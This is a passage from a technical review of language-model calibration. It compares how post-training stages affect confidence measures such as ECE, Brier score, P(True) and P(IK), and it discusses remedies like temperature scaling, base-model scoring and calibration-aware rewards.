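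This looks like overfitting. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss, as pretraining does, but this favours calibration on new questions only if the training data resemble those questions and the model hasn't begun to memorize the data. Neither condition holds after several passes through a small, repetitive dataset.

Zhu and colleagues began RLHF from the model whose calibration three passes through Alpaca had already damaged, and they trained only a LoRA adapter, the method they had found to protect calibration. Their experiment shows that RLHF need not make a damaged model worse, but they didn't test it on a well-calibrated one.

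Later work attributes more of the miscalibration to preference and reward training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three Mistral models and found that calibration stayed fairly close to the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, but not in the DPO version. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied four models after RLHF or DPO and found ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201 on multiple-choice questions. They call the problem universal, but they chose these models partly for their notably poor calibration and left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests.

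Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of Olmo 2 7B on trivia questions with free-form answers in *BaseCal*. The ECE was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after DPO, and 0.212 after the final stage of reinforcement learning. When they used the base model to score the final model's answers, the ECE was 0.027. Each stage therefore added some error, but most of the error was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which fits Zhu and colleagues' account better than the later one. For confidence expressed in words, the ECE instead fell from 0.300 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.227 after DPO and 0.205 after the final stage.

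These studies also use different measures of confidence. Zhu and colleagues use the probability of a single token, Xiao and colleagues use the probabilities of four letters, and Nakkiran and colleagues use the share of sampled answers that agree. Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which can make a model look overconfident. If a model answers "The capital of France is Paris" and gives 50% to "Paris" but nearly 100% to each of the five words before it, the average is about 92%. A training stage that teaches a model to answer in full sentences could raise this average without raising the probability of "Paris".

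The studies therefore disagree partly because their models had different amounts of supervised training on different data, and because the researchers defined confidence differently. No study here gives copies of one base model different post-training and then measures them all in the same way.

### Why rewards and preferences might raise confidence

*Know When You're Wrong*, from Amazon, argues that reinforcement learning damages calibration because of what it rewards. Consider again a set of questions with two possible answers, one of which is right 60% of the time. If a model gives that answer with probability p and earns 1 point for being right, its expected reward is

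0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

The expected reward is highest when p is 1, meaning the model always gives the likelier answer, with 100% confidence but 60% accuracy. Log loss would be lowest when p is 60%, because log loss is a proper scoring rule for p and the reward is not. Common methods such as PPO and GRPO limit how far the probabilities can move in one update, but many small updates in the same direction can still bring p close to 1.

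DPO has no separate reward, but it can have a similar effect. Its loss for a pair of responses is −ln σ(β ln R), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β is a constant, and R is the factor by which training has raised the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. If β is 0.1 and raters choose response A over response B two thirds of the time, the expected loss is lowest when σ(0.1 ln R) equals two thirds, with R measured for A against B. Matching this mild preference exactly therefore means raising the odds of A against B by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the dataset contains only one verdict on the pair, the loss keeps falling as R grows, even beyond 1,024.

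Xiao and colleagues call the result preference collapse, meaning that the model favours the chosen response more strongly than people do. They argue that this extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. Their calibration plots are consistent with this, but their experiments mainly compare ways of repairing the finished models, so they don't show that preference collapse causes the overconfidence on multiple-choice questions.

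Another explanation is that RLHF causes overconfidence through "reward bias", in which the reward model scores confident text higher. Tan and colleagues attribute this idea to Leng and colleagues' *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. Reward bias would most directly affect the confidence that a model writes out. It would not by itself explain why the probability of the letter B goes up when the model writes only a letter.

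Kalai and colleagues, whose theory of arbitrary facts appeared in the previous section, also argue that benchmarks encourage guessing. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's summary, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, the expected score for answering would be p − 3(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, and this is positive only when p is above 75%. The usual scoring can explain why assistants guess so often, but it doesn't by itself explain why post-training damages calibration, because a model could guess every time and still have calibrated probabilities.

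*Know When You're Wrong* also reports an experiment on Qwen3-4B, an assistant whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three copies on the same data, one each with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. The table shows averages over the four tasks in which the model picks from fixed labels, so its confidence is an answer probability.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
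|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 82.0% | 0.795 | 0.165 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 88.7% | 0.857 | 0.022 |
| After GRPO | 85.5% | 0.778 | 0.139 |
| After DPO | 87.5% | 0.791 | 0.120 |

The paper's summary says that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, yet the ECE fell in both cases. The researchers explain that higher accuracy narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence, and the figures support them. If nearly all the error is overconfidence, average confidence is roughly the accuracy plus the ECE, or about 98.5% for the released model, 99.4% after GRPO and 99.5% after DPO. Confidence seems to have risen slightly, as the theory predicts, but it was already too close to 100% to rise much. The experiment would have been a much better test if it had started from a base model.

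### Lost or distorted?

Post-training could remove the information that separates likely answers from unlikely ones, or it could keep that information and only exaggerate the probabilities, which would be much easier to fix.

Kadavath and colleagues found an early sign that post-trained models are miscalibrated because their probabilities are too extreme. Their RLHF-trained assistant looked very miscalibrated, but changing its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Applying a temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 2.5, the power is 0.4, so two options at 97% and 3% become 0.988 and 0.246, which rescale to about 80% and 20%.

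Adjusting the temperature doesn't change which option is most probable, and it uses no new facts about the question. If one temperature corrects calibration on three tests, training must have sharpened the probabilities in roughly the same way on all three. Kadavath and colleagues tried this only in a quick experiment, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't correct.

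Xiao and colleagues' results give some support to the warning. They fitted a temperature to each of their four models using 3,000 questions from three datasets, then tested it on other questions from those datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions. They also tried a short round of fine-tuning on the correct answer letters for the same 3,000 questions. Each cell gives the ECE on the three datasets, then on ARC-Challenge.

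| Model | After RLHF or DPO | With fitted temperature | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195, 0.121 | 0.113, 0.068 | 0.024, 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142, 0.085 | 0.060, 0.022 | 0.038, 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.133 | 0.067, 0.116 | 0.054, 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201, 0.132 | 0.080, 0.099 | 0.065, 0.042 |

On the familiar datasets, adjusting the temperature removed about two fifths to three fifths of the error. On ARC-Challenge, it worked well for Vicuna but hardly at all for Olmo 2. Fine-tuning did better in most cases and slightly raised accuracy, but it trained the models on correct answers, so its success doesn't show that they had kept the information through post-training.

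A drop in AUROC would be more worrying, because correcting the level of confidence can't restore discrimination. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B by sampling twelve answers to each question and using the variation in meaning among them to predict whether the model was right. The AUROC fell from 0.875 for the base model to 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

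Some of this drop may come from the measurement. If a model gives its most likely answer 80% of the time, twelve samples will all be that answer only about 7% of the time. If sharpening raises the 80% to 97%, all twelve will match about 69% of the time. Twelve samples then can't distinguish many questions where the model is somewhat uncertain from those where it is certain, even though the underlying probabilities still differ.

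Cox and colleagues also recovered some of the chat model's discrimination by rewording the questions. When they drew two answers to each of six paraphrases, instead of twelve answers to one wording, the chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base model's scores hardly changed, so rewording closed about half of the gap between the models on both datasets. The chat model often gave the same answer repeatedly to one wording and a different answer to another, so measuring its uncertainty required asking in several wordings. The comparison between the models' AUROCs isn't exact, because they don't get the same questions right.

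### Reading confidence through the base model

Tan and colleagues avoid that difficulty by having two models score the same answer. The post-trained model writes the answer. The base model then reads the question and answer and assigns a probability to each token, and the average of these probabilities is the confidence. On TriviaQA, this reduced the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.212 to 0.027 for Olmo 2 7B.

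Their other method doesn't run the base model when the assistant is in use. At each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the output layer turns the last hidden state into probabilities. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map, a matrix plus a constant, to turn the post-trained model's last hidden state into the one the base model would have had, then fed the result into the base model's output layer. The training used questions and the model's own answers but no answer key. The ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.039, 0.139 and 0.031 for the three models, nearly as low as with the base model itself.

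Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely erase the information needed for calibration. This is reasonable, because the same matrix applies to every question, so it can lower the confidence of a doubtful answer more than that of a safe one only if the post-trained model's hidden state differs between the two. The map also worked about as well on datasets it had not been trained on, whereas the ECE from a fitted temperature was on average 0.089 higher on a new dataset than on the one it was fitted to.

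On TriviaQA, after a temperature was fitted to each post-trained model, their Brier scores were 0.170 for Llama, 0.185 for Qwen and 0.194 for Olmo. The base models' probabilities for the same answers had Brier scores of 0.172, 0.179 and 0.195. Calibration was also similar, so the base models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones hardly any better than the post-trained models' own. On this dataset, post-training seems to have distorted the probabilities but removed little of their information about which answers were right.

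On MMLU, by contrast, the post-trained models had worse Brier scores than the base models, even with the better of two temperature methods. They scored 0.180, 0.162 and 0.190, against 0.147, 0.147 and 0.172 for the base models. The differences in ECE are too small to explain these gaps, so the base models' probabilities seem to have separated right answers from wrong ones better. Post-training may therefore have reduced this separation on MMLU, at least in the output probabilities.

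The base models were also poorly calibrated on some datasets. On Natural Questions, their scores for the assistants' answers had ECEs between 0.230 and 0.316, and on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, between 0.213 and 0.322. These errors are large, though mostly smaller than those of the alternatives that used no answer key. Averaging over tokens may be partly responsible, since easy tokens keep the average high even when most answers are wrong. The theory in the previous section predicts calibration for the total probability of an answer's meaning, not for the average probability of its tokens.

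The method also seems to fail for models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reports that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for nine reasoning models on maths and factual questions. One plausible reason is that the base model reads the whole chain of reasoning before it scores the answer. If the reasoning concludes that x is 12, then "12" is the obvious next token, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

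Zollo and colleagues instead use how often the reasoning model agrees with itself. They draw two responses to each of a few hundred questions and record only whether the final answers match. One pair of responses is too few to measure consistency on a single question, but among all the questions where the model had about the same confidence, the share of matches estimates how consistent its answers are. They then replace each confidence level with its match rate, while ensuring that a higher original confidence never gets a lower replacement. After this, they need only one response per question.

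The relabelling substantially reduced calibration error without an answer key, which again suggests distortion. But it cannot improve how answers are ranked by confidence. Better separation of right answers from wrong ones required training a small predictor, for example on the model's last hidden state. The approach also assumes that consistency indicates accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its two responses will match and its confidence will be high.

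### Training calibration back in

Developers could also repair calibration with a further round of training. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, supervised fine-tuning reduced the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, including three tasks where the model judged its own written answers. *Know When You're Wrong* therefore recommends a short supervised stage after reinforcement learning. For tasks with written answers, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions, which raised accuracy on the GSM8K test from 92.5% to 94.6%. Training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K instead lowered accuracy to 83.1%.

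The paper describes this as restoring calibration, but the training data covered all seven evaluation tasks and included examples of judging answers to them. AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, so the model became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which correcting exaggerated confidence alone would not achieve. Without results on other tasks, we can't tell how much of the improvement is general.

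The researchers also tested the repair's practical effect by letting the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. The released model's confidence was so often close to 0 or 1 that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25.0% to 30.6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could control how often the model looked up documents. At similar lookup rates, though, the benefit was small, because the released model's extreme confidence values already ranked the questions nearly as usefully. The released model gained 7.9 percentage points of accuracy by looking up 21.5% of questions, and the fine-tuned model gained 8.3 points by looking up 19.4%.

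Another possibility is to change the reward so that reinforcement learning no longer favours overconfidence. Zollo and colleagues cite several projects that build calibration into training, including one by Damani and colleagues (2025). In a simple version of the idea, the model writes an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that outcome. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

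p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, the model does best by giving the first and writing "60%", for an expected reward of 0.36. Writing "100%" after the same answer would earn 0.20 on average, and giving the other answer with "40%" would earn 0.16. The model therefore has a reason to be accurate and to report its confidence truthfully.

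The developer needs an answer key to calculate this reward, and the penalty applies only to the confidence the model writes down. The model still gets the most reward by always choosing the likelier answer, so the probability it gives that answer can rise to 100% while its written confidence stays at 60%.

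## Judging an answer that is already on the page

The probability a model assigns to an answer is a poor measure of its confidence when the answer is long or can be worded in many ways, so researchers often use P(True) instead. The prompt from Kadavath and colleagues gives a question, such as who the first US president was, and a proposed answer, "George Washington". It then lists the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and ends with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model then assigns to option A.

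A model usually gives some probability to continuations other than "true" and "false". If it gives 45% to "true", 30% to "false" and 25% to everything else, the raw P(True) is 45% and the normalized P(True) is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compared the two on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Normalizing lowered the average ECE from 0.339 to 0.206 and raised the average AUROC from 0.591 to 0.694. The AUROC could rise only because the probability given to other continuations varied from statement to statement.

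Kadavath and colleagues first tried P(True) on multiple-choice questions, showing the model either the correct option or a random wrong one. Even without seeing the other options, their largest base model was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1.

### A model's own answers

The same base models then judged their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, missing-word puzzles, maths word problems and programming tasks. This was harder. With a fixed prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. On arithmetic, nearly every answer scored above 50%, whether right or wrong. Kadavath and colleagues call this setting zero-shot (without examples), although the prompt contained six examples they had made up.

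Even so, the largest model gave right answers noticeably higher scores than wrong ones. Adding twenty solved examples from the same test to the prompt improved calibration a great deal and AUROC much less. The examples seem mainly to have helped the model express a judgement it could already make as a better-calibrated score. Part of this effect may come from showing the model what share of the proposed answers was right, since a model shown eight correct answers in twenty can lower all its scores accordingly.

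Showing the model other answers also clearly improved P(True) on tasks with short answers, but did less for long solutions. The researchers sampled five answers to a question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model about one of them. For the third US president, the list might read James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington. The list also shows the model how consistent its own answers are, so the gain may come from favouring repeated answers, such as Jefferson here, rather than from judging each answer better.

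A later method makes the comparison outside the prompt by scaling an answer's P(True) against that of plausible alternatives. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), this reduced the ECE of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.161 to 0.065. The AUROC rose only from 0.673 to 0.694, so most of the benefit was again in calibration.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers by models of every other size. Judges of every size found smaller models' answers easier to classify as right or wrong. The researchers suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it considers correct, or that it may be overconfident about them. However, the pattern also held for judges that had written none of the answers. Much of the difficulty therefore probably comes from the answers themselves, because a large model's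 mistakes are more plausible to any judge than a small model's.

Larger models were better judges, and the answers they rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than their answers in general. Small models' low Brier scores on the programming tasks mean little, though, because their answers were almost always wrong and they could score well by calling every answer false.

### Six models before and after post-training

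In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared answer probabilities with P(True) on MMLU. They tested base and post-trained versions of two model sizes from each of three families. They ran the post-trained models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

For answer probabilities, the average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the chat template, and 0.220 with it. Average accuracy across the same three conditions rose from 68% to 72% and then 73%. So most of the increase in ECE came from post-training's changes to the network, and the chat template added a little more. The previous section covers the possible causes.

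For P(True), the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, with all four visible in the prompt. Each cell below gives the ECE and then the Brier score. The post-trained models use the chat template.

| Model | Answer probability, base | Answer probability, post-trained | P(True), base | P(True), post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066, 0.171 | 0.167, 0.201 | 0.191, 0.193 | 0.233, 0.224 |
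| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057, 0.123 | 0.109, 0.143 | 0.027, 0.099 | 0.113, 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043, 0.171 | 0.242, 0.246 | 0.164, 0.173 | 0.214, 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040, 0.114 | 0.137, 0.143 | 0.133, 0.142 | 0.194, 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062, 0.197 | 0.421, 0.416 | 0.021, 0.188 | 0.655, 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103, 0.142 | 0.245, 0.245 | 0.043, 0.180 | 0.318, 0.317 |

Every post-trained model has a higher ECE than its base model on both measures. But a low ECE doesn't show that a base model knows the answers. Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE of the base models at P(True), 0.021, but its Brier score of 0.188 is about the same as the constant 25% forecaster's 0.1875, so a model could get this result without knowing the subject. The base Llama 3.1 70B has a similar ECE, 0.027, but a Brier score of 0.099, which it could only get by separating right options from wrong ones.

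P(True) from Gemma 3 27B also scores close to the uninformative baseline, with a Brier score of 0.180, even though the same base model picks the right letter 73% of the time.

A model can also have useful knowledge despite a high ECE. The base Llama 3.1 8B does poorly on both measures, with an ECE of 0.191 and a Brier score of 0.193. In Murphy's decomposition, its reliability term is at least the square of its ECE, or about 0.036. The uncertainty term is 0.1875, so if we ignore small differences within bins, its resolution must be at least 0.036 + 0.1875 − 0.193, or about 0.03. By the same reasoning, Gemma 3 4B's resolution is at most about 0.02, because its reliability term can't exceed its ECE. Llama 3.1 8B therefore separates right options from wrong ones better than Gemma 3 4B does, even though its ECE is nine times as large.

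After post-training, Gemma 3 4B has an ECE of 0.655. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, its average P(True) is about 90%, although only a quarter of the options are right.

Small differences in the table may be noise because the question set was probably small. Fifteen of the study's 18 accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that it used 285 questions, five from each MMLU subject.

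### Writing the confidence out

The researchers also had the models give a percentage or choose from seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The base models did much worse with both formats than with P(True). Their average ECE was 0.096 for P(True), 0.393 for percentages and 0.340 for phrases. Gemma 3 27B's ECE was 0.043 with P(True) and 0.521 with percentages. Only Llama 3.1 70B gave percentages with a better Brier score than the constant forecaster. Its score was 0.141, which was still worse than its 0.099 with P(True).

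One reason may be that pretraining does little to train a model to write a percentage that matches its accuracy, as an earlier section explained. Another is that the researchers recorded only the single most likely percentage, whereas P(True) uses the probability of a word and so can take any value. If a model gives 40% probability to writing "100%" and spreads the rest over lower figures, its recorded confidence is still 100%. Averaging over all the possible replies would have made the comparison fairer.

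Stated confidence had looked more promising in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and a Llama 2 chat model. Most of the models didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated answer probabilities from the agreement among ten samples. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 with this method, 0.164 with P(True), and 0.068 when it wrote a percentage along with its answer. GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 with sampling and 0.024 with written percentages.

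The improvement was mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions where it was most confident, averaged over every possible cut-off. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT scored about the same with sampling (0.869) as with percentages (0.879), while Claude 1 scored lower with percentages (0.839) than with sampling (0.915).

Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, improved calibration further. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. Base models benefited similarly from seeing brainstormed answers. Reasoning step by step before giving a confidence did not help.

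These results seem to conflict with those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, whose post-trained models had a far higher ECE for percentages than for P(True). But the two studies used different models and had them judge different sets of answers. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model preferred. A model that writes "90%" after almost every answer looks well calibrated on a test where it is usually right, but very badly calibrated when it also has to rate three wrong options per question. GPT-4's percentages were much less well calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit false answers, with an ECE of 0.350 for a single guess. Tian and colleagues also asked only post-trained models to state their confidence, so their study doesn't show that post-training improved this ability.

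### The assistant's turn and the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that post-trained models are too confident in answers presented as their own. To test this, they gave each model the same question and proposed answer, placing the answer either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message. In both cases, they asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

Putting the answer in the assistant's turn raised P(True) by 15.8 percentage points on average, stated percentages by 18.1 points and confidence on the verbal scale by 26.8 points. The effect varied widely and was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages but 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B on the verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the three measures rose by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points, respectively.

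Since exactly one option is right, the four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they totaled between 135% and 243% when the option appeared in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when it appeared in the assistant's turn.

The proposed remedy is to put the model's answer in a user's message and ask the model about it there. The table gives the average ECE and Brier score over the six models.

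| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096, 0.163 | 0.393, 0.342 | 0.340, 0.288 |
| Post-trained, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288, 0.297 | 0.608, 0.547 | 0.501, 0.433 |
| Post-trained, answer in the user's turn | 0.190, 0.208 | 0.429, 0.352 | 0.240, 0.181 |

The remedy helped all six models on average, but it closed the gap more for some than for others. For Llama 3.1 70B, it lowered the ECE of P(True) from 0.113 to 0.022, slightly below the base model's. For Gemma 3 4B, the ECE fell only from 0.655 to 0.403. The average Brier score for P(True) was still 0.208, which is worse than if the models had assigned a probability of 25% every time.

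The best results on the verbal scale look almost too good. Qwen3 4B got a Brier score of 0.060, but it picks the right letter 73% of the time. If it gave 100% to its pick and 0% to the rest, each wrong pick would produce an error of 1 on two of the four options, and its Brier score would be about 0.135. A score of 0.060 would mean that its choice of phrase carried much more information than its choice of letter, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

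The MMLU experiment also doesn't fully support the name "ownership bias". The researchers put all four options into the assistant's turn, one after another, including the three the model would not have chosen. So the effect comes from labelling the text as the assistant's, not from the model having written it. The prompts also differed in more than this label. For the stated measures, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and the assistant version spread over several turns what the user version put in a single message.

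The effect extended beyond multiple choice. On GSM8K, open-ended MMLU questions and TruthfulQA, models were more confident in answers attributed to the assistant, with average increases of 7.5 to 19.6 points. However, stated confidence hardly changed for Qwen3 30B on GSM8K.

Besides raising a model's confidence, asking about "your answer" may make that confidence worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) asked three models "Is your answer correct?" in a separate turn, after they had answered questions about tables. P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61. For Gemini, it was 0.507, almost no better than chance, compared with 0.812 for the confidence it had stated in the first request.

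### Why should authorship matter?

Authorship can be evidence that an answer is correct, even though its correctness doesn't depend on who gave it. Suppose an assistant gets 73% of four-option questions right. We should be 73% confident in an option if we know only that the assistant chose it, but 25% confident if we know only that it was one of the four. In ordinary use, then, text in the assistant's turn is more likely to be correct than an arbitrary suggestion.

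The model, however, can read the question and work out which option it would choose. Learning that it chose that option earlier should then add very little. In the MMLU experiment, each option appeared in the assistant's turn equally often, so the label carried no information and a perfect judge would have ignored it. A model that had learned to rely on the label would look worse in this experiment than in normal conversation, where the assistant's turn contains only answers the model chose.

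*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested models on answers they had chosen themselves. Gemma 3 12B had to pick the latitude of a city from two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then saw advice from a fictitious second model and gave a final answer. Its first answer was visible in half the conditions and replaced with "xx" in the other half. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank.

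The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, which would not be explained by the model copying the letter it saw. Seeing its own choice gave the model no new information about the city, so it should not have become more certain.

A similar difference between roles appears in error correction. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models, success was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of this gap without any training, so the models could often find the error but didn't go back to look for it.

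Tsui attributes the gap to post-training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets he examined, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might mark a correction. Presenting a mistake as the user's helped much less when the models had made the mistake themselves, and they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. A model would rarely make an inserted mistake such as "1 + 1 is 3", so it has the knowledge to reject it. Its own mistakes more often reflect something it doesn't know, and attributing them to the user doesn't give it that knowledge.

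Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, counted only cases where a model explicitly rejected a wrong step. On a set of logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the step when it was in the model's own reasoning, but did in 93.3% of cases when the step also appeared in a user's message. Part of the increase may come from the reminder, because only the user version repeated the wrong step just before asking the model to check. The models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so silence about an error is not a reliable sign that a model is confident in it.

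### Recognizing its own text

A model can be biased towards its own answers only if it can tell which answers are its own. In a chat, the template labels them. Without such labels, a base model would have to recognize its own writing.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested this with summaries and continuations of human texts. They asked the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B whether they had written a given text, and measured how often each model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's. Guessing would give 50%. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on four datasets. The chat model scored 57.2%, 61.0% and 65.8% on three of them, and 52.3% on the fourth, which was not significantly above chance.

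The base model could have used its own probabilities as a clue to who wrote a text. When the researchers measured perplexity on the chat model, it was much lower for machine-written text than for human text, yet the model's judgements hardly followed it. The network can assign high probability to a passage without using that probability to judge who wrote it.

Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model learned its own style from seeing its outputs during post-training, but it may have learned only a style that assistants share. When shown two texts of equal length side by side, it could still often tell its own from a human's, but it could barely tell its own from another assistant's. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to name which of them had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

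So for a base model, judging its own answer is much the same task as judging a stranger's.

### Predicting a judge's marks

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, extended the idea to requests with no single right answer. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples, then had it answer a request and mark its own response from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The target was the marks GPT-5.4 gave the same response. The base model had no training for this task.

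They define calibration as (1 − e/9)², where e is the average error in marks. This measures agreement and can't be compared with an ECE. On HelpSteer2, a set of requests with quality ratings, Qwen scored 0.632, which corresponds to an error of about 1.8 marks. They also ranked the ten possible digits by the model's probabilities, and the judge's mark was among the top five 77% of the time, against 50% for a random choice of five. They conclude that the ability to predict a judge is largely present before any targeted training.

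Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because judges don't use all ten marks equally. A model that always gave itself fairly high marks would beat it without assessing anything, and the results on the four benchmarks look rather like those of such a model. The judge's quality rating averages three of the marks on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Judge's average quality rating | Base model's agreement | Judge's mark among top five |
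|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.788 | 0.702 | 86% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 77% |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 0.568 | 0.517 | 67% |
| WildBench v2 | 0.560 | 0.504 | 67% |

Qwen's predictions agreed most with the judge's marks where the judge was most generous. Llama 3 8B, also tested as a base model, showed nearly the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues describe the predictions as often overconfident, and Qwen's were worse for responses with very high or very low marks than for those in the middle. Comparing the predictions with a constant guess, or measuring whether better responses got higher predictions, would show how much the predictions reflected the quality of each response.

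The researchers then trained Qwen on 160 examples, alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on the judge's marks. Agreement on HelpSteer2 rose to 0.731, and the model kept its accuracy at both ends of the scale. They take the small number of examples as a sign that training brought out an existing ability. This is plausible, but the model went through those examples 15 times and could also have learned how this kind of judge uses the scale. Each model marked only its own responses, so the study can't show whether a model predicts the judge's marks better for its own responses than for someone else's.

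## Predicting, before answering, whether one knows

A model estimating P(True) has a proposed answer to check, but a model predicting whether it will answer correctly has only the question. Its prediction should match its own success rate. The best-known evidence that models can do this comes from Kadavath and colleagues, but they got good results only from models they had trained to make the prediction.

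### Training a predictor

Kadavath and colleagues began with trivia questions. They put ten other questions and answers before each one so that the base model would reply in a format a program could grade, and sampled 30 answers. They then added the value head and fine-tuned the whole network with log loss. P(IK) is the head's output at the last token of the question, before the model starts answering.

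Log loss rewards calibration here for the same reason as in pretraining, but unlike ordinary text, this training data includes how often the model itself answers correctly.

A base model can learn to predict whether it will answer trivia questions correctly. On questions held back from training, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

The experiment doesn't measure how well a base model can do this without training, because a new value head gives arbitrary outputs until it is trained. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to write its prediction as a percentage. They hoped this version could adapt to new tasks from a few solved examples in the prompt, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and used the value head instead. They published no figures for the written version, though they thought it worth returning to.

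### From trivia to other tasks

The researchers then tested the trivia-trained predictor on other tasks and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, a set of passages with a missing word. Neither predictor was trained on GSM8K. The figures below are for the 52-billion-parameter model, and each column heading names the training data.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
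|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor ranked the questions very well, but its probabilities were miscalibrated, so its Brier score was poor. Ranking may be easy there because the problems differ so obviously in difficulty, from 4 + 9 to 622 × 363 − 596.

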